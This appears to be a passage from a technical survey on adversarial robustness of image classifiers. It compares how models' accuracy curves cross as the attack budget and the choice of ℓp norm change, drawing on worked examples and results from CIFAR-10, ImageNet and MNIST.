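An example with nine points shows how the proof works. Five points have label 0 and lie at −9, −13, −13, −17 and −17. Four have label 1 and lie at 11, 11, 15 and 15. Classifier P has its boundary at −8 and classifier Q has its boundary at 8, so both classify all nine points correctly. For budgets up to 8, the attacker can push only label-0 points across P's boundary and only label-1 points across Q's. Moving the points on one side therefore changes only one of the two curves.

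| Budget | Points P still gets right | Points Q still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |

The theorem shows that two models can alternate like this, though real networks rarely do. Results at a few budgets therefore may not show which model is more accurate at the budgets in between. But if model 1's accuracy at the larger of two tested budgets is higher than model 2's at the smaller one, model 1 is more accurate everywhere between them, because neither model's accuracy can rise as the budget grows.

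### Five training methods on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues found crossings in real networks too. They compared versions of a small convolutional network trained with five methods: standard training, adversarial training, KW, MMR+AT and MMR-UNIV. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable upper bound on the loss under attack. MMR+AT combines adversarial training with a penalty for decision boundaries that lie close to the training images. MMR-UNIV applies such a penalty in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms at once.

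The table converts their ℓ∞ robust errors into accuracies, in per cent. The clean accuracies come from the two papers that released the networks, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) and *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019). These papers give slightly different figures for standard training.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
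|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75–77 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 73 | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| MMR+AT | 65 | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| KW | 61 | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| MMR-UNIV | 53 | 46 | 26 | 9 |
| Constant classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adversarial training is ahead at 1/255, but KW is ahead at 4/255 and 8/255 even though its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. Low clean accuracy doesn't explain KW's lead, since MMR-UNIV has the lowest clean accuracy of the five and trails KW at every budget in the table.

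These robust accuracies are upper bounds from PGD attacks, so a stronger attack could change the order. For KW and adversarial training, though, the order at 2/255 is certain, at least on the 1,000 test images that *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* used for its bounds. Certification proved that KW keeps at least 52.0% accuracy there, while attacks showed that adversarial training keeps at most 47.5%. Since adversarial training is well ahead on clean images, the true curves must cross below 2/255. Few published crossings have this kind of proof, which requires a certificate for the more robust model as well as an attack on the other.

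At 8/255, Risse and colleagues rank MMR-UNIV (9% accuracy) above adversarial training (8%), but a constant classifier would beat both. KW's 27% is well above what a constant classifier would get.

### The effect of the training budget

The five methods differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what causes the crossings. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, changed only the budget used in adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, at five ℓ∞ budgets and tested each version at all five. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD, with AutoAttack results in the last column.

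| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 31.29 |

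Each increase in the training budget lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy at a test budget of 8/255, so the accuracy curves of every pair of networks cross. The networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 have almost the same accuracy at a test budget of 4/255. AutoAttack lowers every non-zero accuracy at 8/255 but doesn't change the ranking. It reduces the accuracy of the network trained at 1/255 from 20.50% to 7.12%, which is below the accuracy of a constant classifier.

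The undefended network falls below a constant classifier at a much smaller budget. It has the best clean accuracy in the table, but only 8.94% accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of the standard budget, and AutoAttack reduces that to 2.21%. Beating an undefended network at 2/255 or more is therefore not evidence of robustness, since a constant classifier also beats it.

The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes. These are the ResNet-18 results under PGD for the two largest training budgets.

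| Dataset | Training budget | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 61.08 | 34.30 | 15.93 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 55.62 | 35.20 | 20.10 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4/255 | 55.44 | 42.58 | 33.46 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 51.50 | 41.87 | 36.76 | 0.5 |

With more classes, a low accuracy can still beat a constant classifier. The CIFAR-100 network trained at 1/255 has 5.05% accuracy at 8/255, about five times the 1% a constant classifier gets. On CIFAR-10, where a constant classifier gets 10%, the same accuracy would be about half the baseline.

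Small increases in the training budget have small effects. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) raised the budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.85% to 83.60%, a drop about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

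A large increase in the training budget can reduce accuracy even at the larger budget. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255. With ordinary adversarial training, the larger budget cut clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93% but raised accuracy at 16/255 from 15.77% to 26.73%, so the two networks' accuracy curves crossed. With TRADES, the larger budget lowered clean accuracy from 80.53% to 75.30%, accuracy at 8/255 from 49.42% to 35.12%, and accuracy at 16/255 from 19.27% to 10.10%, about the level of a constant classifier. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict in the training objective. At 16/255 an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to label it "frog". This doesn't explain why accuracy at 16/255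 rose with ordinary adversarial training but fell with TRADES.

If differences in training budget cause many crossings, models trained for the same budget should cross less often. The results of Scionis and colleagues fit this. Among their 30 models they observed only one ℓ∞ crossing beyond the standard budget, between two ImageNet models, probably because most developers train for the budget that leaderboards use. (The ℓ2 rankings were much less stable, and two curves can cross in one norm but not in another.)

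### Why a larger training budget costs clean accuracy

The usual explanation is that some features of an image help classify it but are easy for an attacker to change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that standard training uses every feature that correlates with the label, however weakly, while a robust model cannot rely on the weakly correlated ones.

The trade-off can be calculated exactly for an artificial dataset from that paper, as set out in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000, each weak feature has mean 0.1y and has the same sign as y only 54% of the time, but the sum of the weak features almost always has the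 same sign as y.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to ε. The most damaging attack moves each weak feature by ε against the label. A classifier that adds up the weak features and takes the sign of the total then has robust accuracy

A(ε) = Φ(10 − ε√d),

with Φ as before. With d = 10,000, that is practically 100% on clean data, 97.7% at ε = 0.08, 50% at ε = 0.1 and 2.3% at ε = 0.12. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 90% accuracy at every budget below 1, because a smaller change can't reverse the feature's sign. The curves cross at ε ≈ 0.087. From there until the budget reaches 1, the less accurate classifier is ahead, and its 90% is far above the 50% of a constant classifier.

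At a budget of twice the weak features' mean, the attacker turns each weak feature into equally good evidence for the wrong label. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) studies a standard linear classifier on a similar dataset. The classifier uses both kinds of feature, but the weak ones dominate its decisions. Its clean accuracy is over 99%, but its robust accuracy is less than 0.2% once the budget reaches that size.

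The example also suggests why the training budget matters. An attacker with budget ε can reverse the average direction of any feature whose mean is smaller than ε, so a model trained against that attacker has to ignore such features. A larger training budget rules out more of them. This would explain why the networks of Hou and Liu mostly do best near their own training budget. The network trained at 8/255 would ignore features that are still reliable at 2/255, where it is less accurate than networks trained with smaller budgets.

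Experiments on handwritten digits support this account. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while an adversarially trained one relied on a few strongly correlated pixels. When standard training was first limited to the strongest pixels and then allowed to use progressively weaker ones, clean accuracy eventually rose at the expense of robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds in its theoretical models that the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and would disappear without them. Deep networks learn their own features, which nobody can list in advance, so the explanation is plausible but unproved for them.

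### A crossing without a larger training budget

A different kind of classifier can produce the same pattern. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier from ten small networks, one for each class. Each network learns to tell clean images of its class from adversarially altered images of the other nine, and the classifier picks the class whose network scores highest. Its accuracy was 88.12% on clean images and 72.27% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 90.83% and 70.17% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Its lead over that network grew as the test budget increased.

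The generative classifier was trained at a budget of 0.3 and the model it overtakes at 0.5, so a larger training budget can't explain the result. Yin suggests that learning what each class looks like leads to more meaningful features, and shows that images generated with the generative classifier resemble the training data more closely.

The comparison at 0.5 is less reliable because the two models faced different attacks. The attack on the generative classifier raises the score of one wrong class at a time but is not designed to lower the score of the correct class. An attack that did both might succeed more often. Gowal and colleagues list the ordinary network at 69.24% under AutoAttack, one point below Yin's figure. A similar or slightly larger drop in the generative classifier's accuracy could remove most of its two-point lead.

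### When a lead at a large budget means more robustness

A model with higher accuracy at a large ε is not necessarily more robust. Calling it more robust assumes that the models' measured order is their true order, that the correct label stays the same within the budget, that the order is the same at other budgets, and that the more accurate model does better than a constant classifier. Perturbations large enough to change the correct label are a separate topic, but the other three assumptions can fail in the experiments above.

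Results from Hou and Liu show how a weak attack can lead to the wrong ranking of two models. Their main proposal is a network that receives the attack budget as an extra input. In their headline results, the network is given the true budget each time, so these results do not form the robustness curve of one classifier. With the extra input fixed at 8/255, it is an ordinary classifier, and under PGD it is more accurate than the network trained at 8/255 at every budget tested. It scores 87.44% against 84.07% on clean images and 45.16% against 43.10% at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, however, it scores 25.28% against 31.29%. Its lead at 8/255 was therefore an artefact of PGD, and the two accuracy curves cross between 0 and 8/255. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that their network matches or beats the best adversarially trained one at every budget under all the attacks they used.

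A ranking of models that is correct at one budget may not hold at another. KW is more robust than adversarial training at 8/255 but less robust at 1/255. Calling a model "more robust" without naming a budget is accurate only if it leads at every budget.

Majority-class accuracy is a natural threshold for judging a crossing. If there are K equally common classes, each makes up only 1/K of the images. A model whose true robust accuracy is above 1/K must therefore correctly classify images from at least two classes under every perturbation within the budget, which a constant classifier cannot do. Higher accuracy requires more classes, so if KW's 27% at 8/255 is accurate, KW reliably recognises images from at least three of the ten.

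When two models are both less accurate under attack than a constant classifier, it doesn't matter in practice which one is more accurate. The 9% of images that MMR-UNIV classifies correctly may come from several classes, so it need not resemble a constant classifier. But someone who expected an attack of that size on every input would do better to always give the same answer than to use either MMR-UNIV or the other model, at 8%.

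An earlier crossing may belong in the same category. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that TRADES was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). Shaeiri and colleagues measured only 1% accuracy for an adversarially trained network at 32/255, so both of the benchmark's models were probably far below 10% at ε = 0.15. The benchmark also used the same number of attack steps at every budget, which makes its results at large budgets less reliable.

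Above the line, how much overtaking matters depends on how often attacks occur. Hou and Liu's network trained at 8/255 is 4.44 points less accurate on clean images than their network trained at 4/255, but 4.51 points more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. If every input is either clean or carries an attack of exactly 8/255, the network trained at 8/255 is more accurate overall only when at least about half the inputs are attacks. For KW and ordinary adversarial training, the loss is 12 points on clean images and the gain is 19 points at 8/255, so the break-even share of attacks is about 39%.

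## How the choice of norm changes the curves and their crossings

Nearly all the crossings described so far occur in the ℓ∞ norm. In another norm, the same two models' curves may cross at a different budget, or one model may stay ahead at every budget, because norms differ in how much a perturbation's size grows when it is spread over many pixels. Changing 100 pixel values by 0.1 each gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, the same as changing one of them. The size is 1 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1.

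### What the same ε means in each norm

For any perturbation δ of an input with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞.

A norm ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. By these inequalities, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. (In two dimensions they are a diamond, a circle and a square.) A larger ball gives the attacker more options, so for every classifier

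A∞(ε) ≤ A₂(ε) ≤ A₁(ε),

where the subscript now names the norm.

Göpfert and colleagues derive this ordering, but one sentence of their paper reverses the underlying inequality, giving ‖x‖p ≤ ‖x‖∞. The correct form is ‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖p for every p ≥ 1. They conclude that robustness in ℓ∞ implies robustness in any other norm. This is true at equal ε but rarely useful, because the usual ℓ∞ budgets are so small. If a CIFAR-10 model resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, it is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to the same size, about 0.031. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5, about sixteen times as large.

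The right-hand part of the chain gives the conversion in the other direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The table shows how large a perturbation within each standard budget can be in the other norms, given that no pixel value can change by more than 1.

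| Standard budget | Largest ℓ∞ size | Largest ℓ2 size | Largest ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

At the standard budgets, none of the three balls contains another, so a model's robust accuracies in the three norms can come in any order. An ℓ1 budget of 96.4 would make a separate ℓ∞ test unnecessary, but *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) points out that this is far above the usual 12. The inequalities also compare a model only with itself, so they don't show which of two models has the higher robust accuracy.

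### Linear classifiers: a new norm stretches the curve

For a linear classifier, the effect of changing the norm can be calculated exactly. Let the classifier output the sign of w·x + b, and let m = |w·x + b| for a given input x. To reach the decision boundary, a perturbation δ must satisfy |w·δ| = m. Hölder's inequality limits how much any perturbation can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖p ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

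So δ must have a norm of at least m/‖w‖q to reach the boundary, and some perturbation of exactly that size always does. The norm ‖w‖q is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | m/‖w‖₁ | Shift every value equally, each in the direction that its weight makes harmful |
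| ℓ2 | m/‖w‖₂ | Move straight along w |
| ℓ1 | m/‖w‖∞ | Change only the value with the largest weight |

The number m varies from input to input, but the norms of w do not. A switch from one norm to another therefore multiplies every distance by the same factor, which gives the theorem

A_p(ε) = A_r(cε), with c = ‖w‖q/‖w‖s,

where q and s are the duals of p and r. Göpfert and colleagues proved it for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and Risse and colleagues extended it to every p ≥ 1. The robustness curve of a linear classifier has the same shape in every norm and is only stretched or compressed along the ε axis.

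How far a linear classifier's curve stretches when the norm changes depends on its weights. If the classifier uses only one input value, all norms of its weight vector w are equal, so its curve is the same in every norm. If it weights all d values equally, its ℓ2 distances to the decision boundary are √d times its ℓ∞ distances, and its ℓ1 distances are d times its ℓ∞ distances. Changing the norm can therefore stretch two linear classifiers' curves by very different factors, which can create or remove a crossing.

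### Pixel limits

The theorem assumes that the attacker can use any perturbation, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. For example, a classifier of two-pixel images might take the sign of 3x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The images (0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9) both have m = 1, so the formulas give both a distance of 1/4 in ℓ∞ and 1/3 in ℓ1. Those distances are correct for (0.4, 0.3). In (0.2, 0.9), however, x₁ can fall by only 0.2 before it reaches zero, so x₂ must also fall by 0.4 to reach the decision boundary. The true distances are therefore 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 0.6 in ℓ1. The ratio of the ℓ1 distance to the ℓ∞ distance is 1.33 for the first image and 1.5 for the second, so no single stretch factor fits both.

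At small budgets most pixels can change as much as the attack requires, and the theorem is nearly exact. The limits on pixel values matter more as ε grows, and most of all in ℓ1, where budgets are largest. Without them, the best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier would use the whole budget of 12 on one pixel value, which can change by at most 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best attack within the limits. The attacker pushes each value to the end of its range, starting with the one with the largest weight, until the budget runs out. On a random image this changes more than 2ε values on average, or more than 24 at a budget of 12.

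Earlier ℓ1 attacks only approximated the region of permitted inputs. Croce and Hein showed that these attacks could not reach parts of it and so overestimated robustness. An older ℓ1 curve may therefore be too high, even if the same paper's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves are accurate.

### Curved boundaries change the shape

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so changing the norm can do more than stretch their robustness curves. Göpfert and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional classifier whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the parabola, but at various distances in the other norms.

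For example, the point (0, −1) lies directly below the lowest part of the parabola, where the boundary is horizontal. The shortest route is straight up, which changes only one coordinate, so the distance is 1 in all three norms. The point (1.21, −0.46) lies opposite a part of the boundary that slopes at 45 degrees. The shortest route changes both coordinates by 0.71, so the distance is 0.71 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 1.41 in ℓ1.

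If the test set consists of these two points, both classified correctly, the ℓ2 curve drops from 100% to zero at ε = 1. The ℓ∞ curve drops to 50% at 0.71 and to zero at 1, and the ℓ1 curve drops to 50% at 1 and to zero at 1.41. Because the ℓ2 curve has one step and the others have two, rescaling the ε axis cannot make it match either of them. The difference depends on where the data lie as well as on the boundary. Göpfert and colleagues also give a set of points for which the same parabola produces nearly identical curves in all three norms.

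### A crossing that exists only in ℓ∞

Even with two linear classifiers, which one is more robust can depend on the norm. The artificial dataset from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* provides an example. This time the strong feature equals the label y with a probability of only 0.7, and there are 100 faint features (the weak features of the earlier example), each with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1.

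The weak classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 70% of the time. Since the feature is always 1 or −1, the attacker needs a budget of 1 to move it to the boundary. The classifier's robust accuracy in every norm is therefore 70% when ε is below 1 and zero when ε is 1 or more.

The accurate classifier averages the faint features and takes the sign. Their sum has mean 20y and standard deviation 10, so its clean accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. With a budget of ε, the attacker can move the sum towards the wrong side by 100ε in ℓ∞, 10ε in ℓ2 and ε in ℓ1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives robust accuracies of

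- Φ(2 − 10ε) in ℓ∞,
- Φ(2 − ε) in ℓ2,
- Φ(2 − ε/10) in ℓ1.

| Budget ε | Weak classifier, any norm | Accurate, ℓ∞ | Accurate, ℓ2 | Accurate, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 50.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.1% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.0% | 84.4% | 97.1% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 96.8% |

In ℓ∞, the weak classifier overtakes the accurate one at ε ≈ 0.148. The accurate classifier would stay above 70% accuracy until ε ≈ 1.48 in ℓ2 and about 14.8 in ℓ1. The weak classifier's accuracy has fallen to zero by then, so it never overtakes the accurate one in either of these norms.

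The explanation is the size of the perturbation needed to attack each kind of feature. Cancelling the average signal in all 100 faint features takes a perturbation of size 0.2 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ1. Moving the strong feature to the boundary takes a perturbation of size 1 in every norm. The strong feature is therefore harder to attack than the faint ones in ℓ∞, but easier in ℓ2 and ℓ1.

The result in ℓ2 also depends on the numbers chosen. If the strong feature were right 90% of the time, the weak classifier would overtake in ℓ2 at ε ≈ 0.72 and stay ahead until ε = 1. The curves would still not cross in ℓ1.

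Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the same kind of dataset to prove that no classifier can do well against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Their ℓ∞ budget is twice the mean of a faint feature, which gives a budget of 0.4 here, and their ℓ1 budget is 2. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker make the faint features of a +1 input look like those of a −1 input, and the ℓ1 budget lets an attacker flip the strong feature of a −1 input. Both attacks produce inputs with the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier that gains accuracy against one attack loses the same amount against the other.

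Therefore, no classifier's robust accuracy, averaged over the two norms, can exceed 50%. The accurate classifier has 2.3% in ℓ∞ and 96.4% in ℓ1, an average of 49.3%. The weak classifier has 70% in ℓ∞ and 0% in ℓ1, an average of 35%. A constant classifier has 50% in both norms.

### A crossing that exists in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞

Two classifiers' curves can also cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues show this with two linear classifiers that separate a small dataset perfectly. In ℓ∞ one of them is more robust throughout, but in ℓ2 their curves cross.

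Two points are enough to reproduce the effect. Let classifier U take the sign of x₁ and classifier V the sign of x₁ + x₂. Both classifiers correctly label the points (1, 0.8) and (3, 0) as +1. Their distances to each boundary are as follows.

| Point | U, any norm | V, ℓ∞ | V, ℓ2 | V, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

In ℓ∞, U has the larger distance for both points, so V never gets more points right than U. In ℓ2, V still gets both points right at a budget of 1.1, while U gets only one. At 2.5, V gets neither right and U still gets one, so the curves cross. In ℓ1, U never gets more points right than V. V's distances grow relative to U's from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 to ℓ1 because V spreads its weight over two coordinates.

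### Trained networks in three norms

Real networks show similar reversals. Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks in different norms and tested each network in all three norms. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "All three" is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm. The "strongest of three" network was trained on whichever of the three attacks was most effective on each image.

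| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| Strongest of three | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| Constant classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The networks trained in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 show the same pattern as the artificial dataset. The ℓ∞-trained network has lower clean accuracy but much higher robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, so the two curves cross in that norm. At the standard ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, the ℓ2-trained network remains more accurate. In ℓ1, the ℓ∞-trained network does worse than a constant classifier, although it would look strong on an ordinary leaderboard.

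Training for a norm does not always give the best result in that norm. Risse and colleagues found that training with MMR+AT for ℓ∞ produced better curves in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 than training with it for ℓ2. At common budgets, the ℓ2 version did better than MMR-UNIV in ℓ∞ (at 2/255) but worse in ℓ2 (at 0.1).

A change of norm can also expose a weakness in the attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 0.3. Under gradient attacks, it also appeared robust in ℓ1 and ℓ2. When they added gradient-free attacks, its accuracy was 12.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 10 and 11.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, about the same as a constant classifier's.

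They traced the error to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack within the training budget cannot raise them above that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, because it may change a few pixels by a large amount, but the gradient does not reflect this until a pixel has crossed the threshold. An attack that works well in one norm may therefore fail in another and leave the model's curve far too high.

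### Rankings of 30 models in four norms

A July 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues is much wider, covering 30 models with 1,000 test images for each model and norm. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, it includes ℓ0, which counts how many values the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change.

Model rankings changed with ε on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and also on ImageNet in ℓ∞, where all ten models moved by at least two places. A published ranking therefore depends on both the norm and the budget.

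One pair of CIFAR-10 models, C19 and C9, behaves much like U and V. C19 was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and C9 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, C19 leads by 68% to 36%. Their ℓ2 curves, described earlier, cross beyond the standard budget, where C9 overtakes C19. At the standard ℓ1 budget, C9 is already ahead, by 40% to 10%.

Scionis and colleagues report only one ℓ∞ crossing beyond the standard budgets, between the ImageNet models I3 and I1. I3 leads by 54% to 45% at 4/255, but I1 is ahead at larger budgets. Their tables suggest that there may be more crossings. I3 also leads a third model, I4, by 54.1% to 51.3% at 4/255, yet I4 has the larger area under its curve, so it must be ahead at other budgets. A single crossing also could not move all ten models by two places. Most of the reordering may happen below 4/255, where clean accuracy still has a strong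 influence, or the reported count may be too low.

Differences between norms are even larger than differences between budgets. The table ranks six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under their curves.

| Model | Training norm | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 12 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
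| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ and in the bottom half in every other norm, while C8 ranks near the top in every norm except ℓ∞. At the standard budgets, C6 has 67% accuracy in ℓ∞ and 8% in ℓ1, while C8 has 36% in ℓ∞ and 52% in ℓ1. In ℓ2 they are almost equal at a budget of 0.5, with 62.7% for C6 and 62.2% for C8. C16 ranks first in ℓ0 but has 0% accuracy in ℓ∞ at 8/255, where a constant classifier would have 10%.

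The ImageNet rankings agree better across norms than the CIFAR-10 rankings do. Three models, I4, I9 and I10, are near the top in all four norms. All ten ImageNet models were trained in ℓ∞, whereas the CIFAR-10 models were trained in several norms, which probably explains much of the contrast. Huang and colleagues also found that, in their general-purpose networks, drift predicted the damage from longer attacks about as well in ℓ∞ (rank correlation 0.819) as in ℓ2 (0.811).

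Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that their results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients. Masking can affect some norms and not others, as it did with the MNIST network, so a few of the differences between norms could come from the attacks. Masking is unlikely to explain C6's low ranks in three norms, because a stronger attack could only lower its curves further.

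### Choosing a norm

The best reason to test in a single norm is that it matches the changes an attacker can make or the disturbances the model will encounter. Slight changes across a whole image suggest ℓ∞, while large changes to a few pixels suggest ℓ0 or ℓ1. Göpfert and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the notion of closeness that best represents the perturbations they want to guard against. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* likewise says that the right set of perturbations depends on the application.

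Human perception can't determine which norm to use, because whether a person notices a change depends on the image, as Göpfert and colleagues note, whereas a norm gives the same change the same size in every image. Comparability with earlier results is a practical reason to use ℓ∞ at 8/255, but it doesn't show that real attacks take that form. If the evaluator has no specific threat in mind, a claim that a weak classifier overtakes a stronger one should name the norm, because the curves may not cross under a different one.

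Reporting results in several norms guards against choosing a norm that happens to favour one model. It also matters for security, because an attacker who can choose the type of perturbation will choose the most damaging one. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that their average robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower over several norms than in ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in each model's worst norm.

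Averaging accuracy across norms can hide a complete failure in one of them. The share of images classified correctly under every attack would reveal that failure, but it depends on how severe the budgets are relative to one another. For Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network, this share is 6.3%, the same as its accuracy in ℓ1 alone, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks don't lower it further. A smaller ℓ1 budget would raise the share without any change to the model. Separate curves for each norm avoid these problems, and majority-class accuracy can serve as the baseline in all of them because it is the same in every norm.

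An evaluator who can afford only two norms has some reason to pick ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For a linear classifier, ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ times ‖w‖∞, and together with the distance formulas this gives

d₂(x) ≥ √(d₁(x) · d∞(x)),

where each subscript names the norm of the minimal adversarial distance. A linear classifier that withstands the standard budgets of 12 in ℓ1 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ must therefore withstand about 0.61 in ℓ2, which is more than the standard 0.5. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.614.) For classifiers of any shape, a theorem from *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* guarantees only about 0.22.

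Croce and Hein tested whether the linear formula or the general guarantee better predicts the ℓ2 robustness of networks. They briefly retrained a network with each of several pairs of budgets, from 16/255 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1 to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 24 in ℓ1. The linear formula predicts the same ℓ2 robustness for every pair, while the general guarantee ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured ℓ2 curves were all similar, as the linear formula predicts. This supports leaving out ℓ2 when computing time is short, though the evidence comes from only one network.

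Testing in every norm would still miss some attacks. Tramèr and Boneh rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. A network trained in ℓ∞ had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, but 8.9% against the worst of these rotations and shifts. A rotation or shift can change nearly every pixel value by a large amount, putting it far outside the usual budget in any of the norms, even though a person would still recognise the object.

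## When a perturbation is large enough to change the correct answer

Rotating a photograph doesn't change which object it shows, but some other changes within the budget turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Robust accuracy still counts only the original label as correct, because it assumes that perturbations preserve the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this assumption subtle. It is safe for tiny changes but can fail for large ones.

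### How a fixed label rewards unresponsive classifiers

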